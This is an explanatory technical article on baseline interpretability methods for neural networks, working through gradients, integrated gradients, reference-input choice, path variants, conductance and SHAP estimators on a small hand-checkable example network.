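# Baseline methods for explaining neural networks: integrated gradients, SHAP, Grad-CAM, attention, probes, PCA and sparse autoencoders

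## Three different questions about a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. People design the training procedure that sets the weights from examples, but nobody writes down what the finished weights should compute. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what a network has learned and why it gives the outputs it gives. The field is older than today's language models. In 1991 Elman applied principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901, to the internal states of a small network as it processed sentences word by word, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

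Researchers with a new method for explaining networks usually compare it with some of these seven older ones: integrated gradients, SHAP, Grad-CAM, attention analysis, probes, principal component analysis (PCA) and sparse autoencoders. These methods do not all answer the same question, so two of them can give different results for the same network without either being wrong.

### Layers, activations and gradients

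A network computes in steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The list of numbers a layer outputs for one input is the layer's activation for that input. An activation is a vector, so one with 500 numbers is a point in a space of 500 dimensions.

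A network small enough to check by hand makes this easier to follow. It has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, then two hidden units, h1 and h2, then one output, f:

- h1 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
- h2 = 5·x3
- f = 1 − h1 + 0·h2

The unit h1 measures how far x1 + x2 falls short of 1, and is zero once the sum reaches 1. So f equals the smaller of x1 + x2 and 1. The unit h2 holds x3 scaled up by 5, but the output multiplies h2 by zero, so x3 has no effect on f.

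| Input (x1, x2, x3) | h1 | h2 | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 1) | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| (0, 0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose someone wants to explain the output for (1, 0.5, 1), the top row. An obvious tool is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as one input changes slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that practitioners routinely debug a linear model's prediction by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its input. The gradient is a deep network's natural counterpart to those coefficients.

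Here the gradient is zero for all three inputs. At (1, 0.5, 1) the quantity inside the ReLU is −0.5, so a small change to x1 or x2 leaves h1 at zero and the output at 1. But x1 and x2 did produce that output, since setting both to zero drops f from 1 to 0. The gradient for x3 is zero because x3 never affects the output, and the gradient alone can't distinguish x3 from x1 and x2.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the one-input network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though the output differs from its value at x = 0. The gradient therefore violates a requirement they propose, called sensitivity. If an input and a reference input differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

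Larger networks, including the transformers behind ChatGPT and Claude, have many layers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token starts out as a vector. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the token's vector, so after any layer it equals the initial vector plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write out the sum without the normalisation steps, arguing that for a fixed input those steps are close to a rescaling. The sum is useful for interpretation because it lets researchers split an activation, at least on paper, into the contributions of separate components.

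### Features as directions

A layer is easier to interpret when each unit stands for one recognisable thing. Some units do, such as the curve detectors in the early layers of an image network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) cite in *Toy Models of Superposition*. But many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and units that stand for only one thing seem to be rare in large language models.

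There is no reason to expect clean units in the residual stream. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that take input from it gives a network that computes the same function with completely different coordinates. The hidden units of an MLP are different because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinates special. Such coordinates are called a privileged basis.

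This motivates the idea that a feature, a property of the input such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a direction in activation space that need not line up with any unit. The linear representation hypothesis states that an activation is approximately a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. In a famous example from word vectors, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If the hypothesis holds, researchers can measure a feature by projecting the activation onto its direction, and strengthen it by adding more of that direction. Barez and colleagues cite the success of linear probes and steering as evidence for the hypothesis, and some well-documented nonlinear representations as evidence against it. They conclude that it is a useful approximation in some settings.

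There is no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the third but admit that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a feature must predict a concept and also have a causal effect on behaviour connected with that concept. By that definition, the direction of h2 in the small network is not a feature, even though x3 can be read directly from it. A looser definition, any property that the network represents, is easier to work with in experiments, provided one treats whether the network uses the property as a separate question.

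A space of n dimensions has at most n directions that are all perpendicular to each other. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions, along directions that overlap. Many more features can fit this way, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. However, the overlap causes interference, so a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up some of the others. If features are sparse (absent from most inputs), they rarely interfere.

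Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give an even smaller example that can be checked by hand. They store two on-off features, a and b, in the single number a − b, which is 1 if only a is on, −1 if only b is on, and 0 if neither is. A decoder with a ReLU fails only when both features are on, because the number is then also 0. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently of the other, this happens once in 400 inputs, and the decoder recovers about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best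 linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are. So a low linear probe score does not show that the information is missing.

Shi and colleagues define features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover every one of them to a stated accuracy. Polysemantic units do not automatically satisfy this definition. If two features lie along the perpendicular axes of two units, rotating the space by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features, but the feature directions remain perpendicular. The small network above also fails the definition, even though it has three inputs and only two hidden units, because h1 depends only on the sum of x1 and x2, and no decoder can recover the two values separately.

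Barez and colleagues call superposition in large language models a hypothesis rather than an established fact. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would carry over from their toy models to real networks.

### Attribution, decoding, decomposition

Attribution is the question of which parts of an input produced the network's output. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list of scores, one for each part of the input, measuring its contribution to the prediction relative to a reference input. For the small network, the list has three numbers. Integrated gradients, SHAP and Grad-CAM are all attribution methods, and each explains the output for a particular input. Integrated gradients accumulates gradients along a path from the reference input to the actual one. SHAP averages the effect of adding a part to different combinations of the other parts. Grad-CAM uses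 gradients to turn a layer's activations into a heat map over an image.

The decoding question is what information the activations contain. To answer it, a researcher chooses a property in advance, collects labelled examples, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations. The result applies to that property across the dataset and does not take the network's own output into account.

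In the small network, attribution and decoding give opposite results for x1 and x3. Dividing h2 by 5 recovers x3 exactly, but x3 contributed nothing to the output. The input x1 helped to produce the output, but its value can't be recovered from the hidden layer, because the activation is (0, 5) for (1, 0.5, 1) and for every other input with x3 = 1 and x1 + x2 of at least 1.

Decomposition is the question of what parts the activations are made of, and answering it requires no labels. PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, usually far more than the layer has dimensions, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Somebody then has to work out what the directions mean, if anything. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, make the same distinction between probing,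 where the researcher supplies the concepts beforehand, and dictionary learning, which discovers them in the activations.

The remaining method, attention, is disputed. For each token, each attention head (one of several units working in parallel inside an attention module) computes a set of weights over the tokens it can draw on. The weights are positive, add up to 1, and determine how much information the head takes from each token. Each weight belongs to one head in one layer, and it shows what share comes from a position, but not what information the vector there carried by that layer or how later layers used the result. Because the weights resemble attribution scores, people have often treated them as such, and critics and defenders have argued since 2019 over whether they explain a prediction.

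Other authors group these methods differently. Davies and Khakzar put probes and dictionary learning together under "semantic interpretation", while Barez and colleagues class sparse autoencoders with mechanistic methods and probes with concept-based ones. The categories also overlap, since one can compute attribution scores for hidden units as well as for pixels or words. Sorting methods by the question they answer is still useful because it shows which results could contradict each other.

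### Present is not the same as used

Suppose a second network has the same two hidden units but the output f = 1 − h1 + h2. Its activations are identical to those of the first network on every input, so any procedure that works from activations alone, with or without labels, must return the same result for both. But the second network depends heavily on x3, while the first ignores it. So no probe, PCA or sparse autoencoder fitted to the activations can show by itself whether a network uses the information those activations carry.

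With only two hidden units, we can see that h2 doesn't affect the output because its output weight is zero. A network with dozens of layers has no single weight to check, but we can change an activation, run the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes. On the input (1, 0.5, 1), changing h2 from 5 to 0 leaves the output at 1, while changing h1 from 0 to 1 lowers it to 0.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example, a network that adds three integers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two integers and another holds the third. Both values can be decoded perfectly, but the output depends only on a different unit, which holds the total. The paper also tests BERT, a language model from Google, on judging how one sentence logically relates to another. Probes found the relation between matching noun phrases in nearly all the locations examined,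 and correcting for what a probe can learn by itself made no qualitative difference. But when the researchers swapped in activations from other inputs, the swaps changed the output as the relation would predict in only a small number of locations.

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues trained linear probes for a property such as part of speech, deleted the directions the probes found, and repeated this until the probes could find nothing more. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. They concluded that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the task, according to the summary in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). However, the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a 2018 experiment in which researchers used a probe's gradients to alter activations and concluded that probes can find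 features the network uses.

Attribution methods differ because a gradient is already a kind of intervention, though an infinitesimal one. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) of Guide Labs, a company that builds its own interpretable language model, object in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that people usually care about the effect of removing or substantially changing something, and that a gradient approximates this well only where the network is roughly linear. An attribution score also doesn't show what a unit represents. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* gives an example in which one hidden unit holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. Both contribute 7 to the output and get the same score, even though they added different numbers.

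Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that separates such cases. The weakest claims are that a decoder predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activations, or recovers it to a stated accuracy. Stronger claims are that the method has found the feature's actual direction, or that a reconstructed activation can replace the original without changing the network's behaviour. The strongest are that an intervention changes behaviour through the supposed route, and that the explanation predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to. In the small network, x3 is encoded and fully recoverable, but it fails the intervention test.

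Interventions can mislead too. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) collects earlier findings that some interventions left the target information recoverable, while others had most of their effect by damaging other properties correlated with the target. The table above shows a third problem. Removing x2 alone from (1, 0.5, 1) leaves the output at 1 because x1 is enough by itself, so testing the inputs one at a time would suggest that x2, like x3, has no effect. But once x1 is gone, removing x2 lowers the output by 0.5. A change in the output is good evidence that the network uses the removed part, but no change may only mean that another part made up for it.

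## Integrated gradients

In the small network above, the gradients for x1 and x2 are zero at (1, 0.5, 1) because the output has levelled off. Researchers call this saturation, and it happens in large networks too. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) faded photographs in from a reference image and tracked the output of Inception V4, an image classifier. The score for the correct class rose early in the fade and was barely changing by the end, so a gradient taken at the full photograph doesn't reflect the earlier rise.

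Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, collects gradients along the whole fade. Take an input x, a reference input x′ and a network F. Move in a straight line from x′ to x, average the gradient for each input along the way, and multiply that average by the distance the input has moved:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of the line covered so far.

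For the small network, let the reference input be (0, 0, 0), where the output is 0. At a fraction α of the way from there to (1, 0.5, 1), x1 + x2 equals 1.5α, which reaches 1 when α is 2/3. The gradient for both x1 and x2 is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so its average along the path is 2/3 for each. Multiplying this average by the change in each input gives x1 a score of 2/3 and x2 a score of 1/3. The gradient for x3 is 0 everywhere, so x3 scores 0. Unlike the plain gradient, these scores distinguish x3 from the two inputs that produced the output.

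Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so software averages the gradient at several points on the line. Suppose we divide the line into four equal steps and use their midpoints, α = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The gradient for x1 and x2 is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the last, which averages to 0.75. The scores are 0.75, 0.375 and 0. They add up to 1.125, but the output rose by 1, so the approximation is off by 0.125. With 20 steps, the total is 0.975.

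The same check works on any network, because the exact scores must add up to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend always running it and adding steps if the gap is too big. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The check covers only the total, so it misses errors that cancel between inputs.

The method can help with debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the word "charles" pushed the network towards "yes or no". In a chemistry network, they found that atoms with different neighbours got identical scores, which led them to a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and bonds.

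### What the axioms rule out

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the method by listing properties that any attribution method should have. They had tried to design an experiment for choosing a method, but no experiment could show whether a wrong-looking score was due to the method, the network or the altered data used in the test.

*Sensitivity* requires a nonzero score for an input if changing that input alone changes the output. Plain gradients fail this requirement. Two older methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, also fail it, because they pass a score back through a ReLU only if that ReLU is on at the given input. In the small network, the ReLU is off at (1, 0.5, 1), so no score passes back through it.

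*Implementation invariance* requires identical scores for any two networks that give equal outputs on all inputs. For example, deleting h2 from the small network doesn't change its function, so it must not change the scores. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores back one layer at a time, violate this axiom because they replace gradients with differences between two points. Gradients obey the chain rule, so they are the same however a function is split into steps, but this isn't generally true of differences. The axiom also means that input scores can't distinguish two networks that compute the same outputs in different ways, which is a limitation for anyone studying a network's internals.

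*Completeness* requires the scores to sum to F(x) − F(x′). Multiplying each input by its gradient at x doesn't satisfy completeness. In the small network, the products sum to 0 while the output rises by 1. Completeness also puts the scores in the same units as the output, so a score of 2/3 means two thirds of a point of output.

The 2017 paper treats completeness as a stronger version of sensitivity. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this isn't true of attribution methods in general. If only x1 changed, a method could attribute the entire change in output to x3 and still satisfy completeness. Integrated gradients can't do this, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for an input that didn't change.

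Completeness needs a stricter condition than the original paper gave. Lerma and Lucas (2021) show in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that continuity and a gradient almost everywhere are not enough, because the line from the baseline to the input might run along points where the gradient doesn't exist. For example, F = max(x1, x2), which is easy to build from ReLUs, has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the two inputs are always tied. Just off that line, the scores exist but are unstable. Moving the input from (1.001, 1) to (1, 1.001) shifts all the credit from x1 to x2. Exact ties along a whole line should be rare in practice, but near-ties may not be.

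### Do the axioms single out one method?

The straight line is one of many paths from x′ to x. In the small network, raising x1 to 1 first and then x2 gives scores of 1, 0 and 0, while raising x2 first gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Both sets of scores are complete, and both assign x3 a score of 0. Methods that accumulate gradients along a path are called path methods. Averaging the scores over every order of raising the inputs one at a time gives Shapley values, the basis of SHAP.

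Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line in two steps. First, they claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, linearity and the requirement that an input scores zero if the function does not depend on it. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate scores. Second, they claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, meaning that two inputs get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both x and x′. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, also satisfy all these conditions.

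Neither step holds as stated. The result behind the claim about path methods comes from economics, where the problem is how to divide the cost of a project among people who make demands on it. Lundstrom and colleagues observe that in this setting a larger demand never lowers the cost, and nobody's share is negative. A network's output can fall when an input rises, so negative scores have to be allowed. Methods that use paths on which an input reverses direction then satisfy the listed axioms too, but they can give an input a negative score even when the output never falls on the way from x′ to x. Lundstrom and colleagues therefore add an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids this. They show that, for functions with continuous gradients, the only methods left are averages over paths on which no input reverses direction, and they extend this result, under some conditions, to networks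 with ReLUs.

The symmetry step fails because the axiom applies only when the two inputs have equal values at both ends of the path. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight in those cases and curved in the others, and it still satisfies the axiom. They admit that the example is artificial and see it as no reason to give up the straight line.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repair the uniqueness claim with different sets of axioms in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. One set keeps symmetry and adds that scores must not depend on units, so converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius does not change them. Among path methods in which no input reverses direction along the path, only integrated gradients satisfies both axioms.

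Another set of axioms includes proportionality, which requires the scores to be proportional to the inputs when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the reference is zero. If we ignore x3, the small network is such a function, so the axiom requires the 2:1 split that we found. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural for investors sharing a return than for inputs to a network.

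Integrated gradients is unique only relative to axioms that one might reasonably reject. For F = min(x1, x2) with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, since x1 is the smaller value along the line from reference to input, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

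### Choosing the reference input

None of the axioms says which x′ to use, and the scores depend on it heavily. Here are the scores for the same input, (1, 0.5, 1), with four reference inputs:

| Reference input | Output there | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

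The attributions in every row satisfy completeness. In the second row, x2 gets zero attribution because it already has its reference value. In the last row, the network is saturated along the whole line, so there is no change in output to attribute to the inputs.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference where the output is close to zero, which only the first row satisfies. They say it should also contain no signal. A photograph of a microscope, subtly altered so that the score for "elephant" is zero, would meet the first condition, but the alterations would show up in the attribution. They suggest a black image for image networks and all-zero word vectors for text. The zero vectors don't correspond to any real text, but the researchers found that they work well, since training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors.

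With a black reference, a black pixel always gets a score of zero, whatever the network does with it, because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero. The black parts of a killer whale can therefore never be highlighted. Sturmfels and colleagues give a medical example, in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the reference is zero, a patient whose blood sugar is zero gets a score of zero for it, though that level would be fatal. Black fur and zero blood sugar are not absences, which weakens the defence that these scores are correct because a reference is supposed to stand for absence and absent things shouldn't get credit.

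Changing the reference's colour only changes which pixels the method misses, so Sturmfels and colleagues looked at other kinds of reference. One is the valid image in which each pixel is as far as possible from its value in the input. This image still contains a lot of information about the original, so it is a poor substitute for missing information. A blurred copy of the input is closer to what people mean by that, but pixels that resemble their neighbours hardly change under blurring, so the method favours edges and fine texture over smooth areas. With random noise as the reference, some pixels will match it by chance and score near zero.

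Averaging the scores over many references evens out the effect of chance matches between the input and any single reference. The references can be noise or examples from the training data, and the version that uses training data is called expected gradients. The scores then sum to the output minus the *average* output over the references, and the calculation needs more samples to converge. Averaging over training images avoids overlooking pixels of one particular colour, but *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it often exaggerates the importance of irrelevant background.

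Sturmfels and colleagues also used each reference to rank the pixels of 1,000 images, then removed the top-ranked pixels to see how fast the network's score fell. Uniform noise and training images did well, and the blurred reference did equally well when pixels were removed by blurring, so they declined to name a best reference. The blurring result suggests that the test partly measures whether the reference and the removal method represent missing pixels in the same way.

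That seems right, because changing the reference changes the question. It can be sensible to ask why the model gave this output rather than its output for a black image, or rather than the average output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that researchers should report choices such as the reference and the path along with the heat map. If a comparison runs integrated gradients with only one default reference, the result reflects that reference as much as the method.

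### Bending the path

Attribution maps for photographs often look speckled, with high scores scattered over areas unrelated to the object. One suspected cause is that the straight-line path changes every pixel at the same rate and passes through images where the gradient fluctuates. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) instead chooses the path step by step, each time changing the pixels with the smallest gradients. For a picture of a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot. Other variants gradually remove blur from the image, or keep the intermediate images realistic with a generative model, which has to be trained separately.

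A recent variant fixes in advance the order in which the path changes the input. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies singular value decomposition to the difference between the input and the reference, splitting it into a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. In photographs, the large patterns tend to be broad shapes, and the small ones texture and noise. The path adds the largest patterns first, with some overlap between them; at maximum overlap, it becomes the straight line used in standard integrated gradients. The method still satisfies completeness and implementation invariance, and still gives unused inputs a score of zero. Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better benchmark results than earlier path methods, with almost no extra computation.

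Their path can also give a black pixel a nonzero score, even when the reference is black. Take a two-by-two image with three white pixels and one black one. The largest pattern on its own raises the black pixel to about 45% of full brightness, and adding the smaller pattern returns it to black. The pixel can get a score because its brightness changes along the path. But since the brightness rises and then falls, the method is outside the class that non-decreasing positivity allows, and the score depends on a temporary change that is an artifact of the decomposition.

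Kim and colleagues' construction is optimal in that it keeps as much of the image as possible for a given number of patterns. They state that this doesn't make the scores more faithful to the network, and that the straight-line path doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. A cleaner map is easier to read, but it is worse if the network does respond to scattered texture and the map hides this.

### Scoring units and connections

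The same integral can also score a network's hidden units. As the input moves along the line, each unit's activation changes. The unit's score, called its conductance, is the sum of these small changes along the path, each multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that unit.

In the small network, h1 falls from 1 to 0, and the output changes by −1 for each unit increase in h1, so the conductance of h1 is 1. h2 rises from 0 to 5, but its output weight is zero, so its conductance is also zero. The two scores again sum to the change in output.

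One can also keep the inputs separate and ask how much of an input's score passes through a given unit. Lundstrom and colleagues write this as

score of xᵢ through hⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

with both gradients taken at the same point on the line. For the small network this gives 2/3 for x1 through h1, 1/3 for x2 through h1, and 0 for x3 through h2. Adding over units recovers the input scores, and adding over inputs recovers the conductances. Here each pair is joined by a single weight, so these are scores for individual connections. In a deeper network the formula lumps together every route from the input to the unit, but one can follow a chain of units through several layers by multiplying in more gradients.

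Lundstrom and colleagues tested the unit scores on ResNet-152, an image classifier, by setting units to zero in order of average conductance. In a convolutional layer, removing the highest-scoring units first quickly destroyed accuracy, while removing the lowest-scoring units first generally preserved it better than removing units in random order. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference, which they attributed to importance being spread evenly across that layer.

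They also took a photograph of two traffic lights and, for each unit, added up the scores flowing through it from the area around the right-hand light. Removing the top 1% of units by this total raised the network's confidence from 0.981 to 0.996 and moved the attribution to the left-hand light. Removing the top 1% by ordinary conductance lowered confidence to 0.939 and left a diffuse attribution map. The first set of units therefore seemed specific to the right-hand light, although the network could classify the picture without them.

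Scores for hidden units can't satisfy implementation invariance, because two networks with the same outputs may have entirely different units. A hidden unit's activation may also rise and then fall, even when every input moves steadily along the line. Paths that reverse direction like this looked like a loophole in a uniqueness proof when only inputs were considered, but they are hard to avoid inside a network.

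## SHAP

Raising the small network's inputs from zero one at a time gave scores that depended on the order. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley dealt with the same difficulty in game theory, while working out how cooperating players should share their joint earnings. He averaged each player's contribution over every possible order. SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) applies this to models, treating the inputs as the players and the output as the earnings.

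Many orders put the same inputs ahead of a given input i, so we can group the orders by the set S of inputs that come before it:

score of xᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and n is the number of inputs. The value function v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The fraction is the share of the n! orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

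Suppose we set absent inputs to zero in the small network. At (1, 0.5, 1), v is 0 with no inputs, 1 with x1 alone, 0.5 with x2 alone and 1 with both. So x1 adds 1 in half of the orders and 0.5 in the other half, which averages to 0.75. x2 adds 0 or 0.5, which averages to 0.25, and x3 never adds anything. Integrated gradients gave 2/3, 1/3 and 0 from the same reference input. Both sets of scores add up to 1, the full change in output, so we can't use the total to decide which is better.

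Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy all four of the following axioms. Efficiency is the same requirement as completeness in integrated gradients. The dummy axiom gives zero to an input that never changes v, and symmetry gives equal scores to two inputs that always add the same amount to v. Additivity requires that when two value functions are added together, each input's score for the combined function is the sum of its scores for the two functions.

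*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) outlines the proof, which starts with games whose value is 1 if every member of a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. In each of these games, the first three axioms require the group's members to share the 1 equally and everyone else to get 0. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity, a slightly stronger form of additivity, determines the attributions for all value functions. In the small network, v is the sum of 1 if x1 is present, 0.5 if x2 is present, and -0.5 if both are present. Splitting the last term equally subtracts 0.25 from each feature, which leaves 0.75 for x1 and 0.25 for x2.

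Additivity is the hardest of these axioms to defend. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, note that game theorists have described it as a mathematical convenience. Without it, a method could satisfy the other axioms by giving every non-dummy input the same score, which would be 0.5 each for x1 and x2.

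Even with additivity, SHAP can give very different inputs equal scores. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. If any input is absent, the expected product is zero, so all inputs get the same score. For inputs of 10, 0.1 and 1, the product is 1 and each input gets 1/3. The equal split is defensible because losing any one input has the same effect, but it doesn't show which value was unusual.

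### What Lundberg and Lee added

Researchers had already used Shapley values to explain models when Lundberg and Lee (2017) published *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They observed that six existing methods, including DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and LIME, use the same kind of simplified model, a constant plus one number for each input that is present. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an input.

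Lundberg and Lee then proposed three requirements for those numbers. Local accuracy means that the constant and the numbers add up to the actual output. Missingness means that an input already missing from the example gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, that input's number must not fall. They argued that only Shapley values meet all three requirements, so methods that return anything else must violate local accuracy or consistency.

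Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof has a gap because it treats symmetry as redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample that adds inputs in a single fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. For the function x1·x2·x3, with all inputs at 1 and absent inputs set to zero, the product stays at zero until the last input is added. That input therefore gets all the credit, yet the scores meet all three requirements. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restores uniqueness by adding a symmetry condition and restating consistency.

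But the scores are unique only for a particular choice of v. In game theory, v is given because it is the money each group of players earns. Most networks can't run with an input missing, so we have to define v for them. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's average output over data that matches the example on the inputs in S. The scores then add up to the output minus the average output, so they explain why this prediction differs from a typical one.

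### Avoiding 2ⁿ evaluations

With n inputs there are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, which is 8 for the small network, about a million for 20 inputs, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. If v involves averaging, each set requires many runs of the model. The simplest shortcut is to sample random orders of the inputs. Each order takes only n + 1 evaluations and gives a rough estimate for every input.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, switches off random sets of inputs, records the outputs, and fits a linear model to them with one coefficient per input. They proved that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the fit covers all sets and gives a set of s inputs the weight

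(n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)]

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size. With 15 inputs, a set containing one input has a weight of 1/15, and a set of seven has a weight of about 1/26,000. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly there. In their tests, KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations than sampling orders for similar accuracy.

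The linear model can still fit badly elsewhere. For the small network, it is off by 0.25 on four of the six partial sets. For example, it predicts 0.75 for x1 alone, where the true output is 1. No choice of scores could fix this, because x1 and x2 overlap in their effect and a sum of separate contributions can't represent that overlap.

DeepSHAP is faster because it calculates Shapley values for each small component of the network separately, then combines them by passing scores back from the output. In the small network, the sum inside the first ReLU falls from 1 to −0.5 as the inputs rise from zero, while h1 falls from 1 to 0. DeepSHAP therefore counts each unit of change in the sum as 2/3 of a unit of change in h1. If we treat the sum and the ReLU as separate components, it gives scores of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which match integrated gradients but not the exact Shapley values.

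DeepSHAP's scores also depend on how the function is implemented. Sundararajan and Najmi show that for x1·x2·x3, with inputs of 1 and a reference of zero, multiplying x1 and x2 first gives scores of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, while multiplying x2 and x3 first gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 each. DeepSHAP therefore violates implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind integrated gradients.

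Despite its name, GradientSHAP is similar to integrated gradients. It picks random reference inputs and a random point on the line from each reference to the input. It then multiplies the gradient at each point by the input minus the reference, and averages the results. This average estimates expected gradients. With zero as the only reference, it too converges to 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the small network.

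The two families are mathematically linked, though. Sundararajan and Najmi cut each input into equal pieces and treat every piece as a separate player. As the pieces shrink, the Shapley values of a smooth function approach integrated gradients. In the small network, x1 scores 0.75 with one piece per input, exactly 2/3 with two (by coincidence), and 0.675 with three, and its score converges to 2/3 as the number of pieces grows.

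TreeSHAP avoids the enumeration by following the branches of a decision tree, so it doesn't apply to neural networks. A paper that reports "SHAP scores" for a network must have used one of the other algorithms, and readers need to know which.

### What counts as absent

Consider a model that outputs x1 and ignores x2. In the data, x2 is always a copy of x1, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. We want to explain the output for (1, 1). If we know only x2, the expected output depends on how we fill in x1. Drawing x1 independently of x2 gives 0.5, while using only data in which x2 is 1 gives 1, because x1 must then be 1 too.

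| Known inputs | v if we replace absent inputs independently | v if we condition on the known inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Averaged over the two orders, the scores are 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2 with independent replacement, and 0.25 for each with conditioning. Researchers call these two ways of removing an input interventional and conditional, respectively. They give the same scores if the inputs are independent of each other, which is rarely true of real data.

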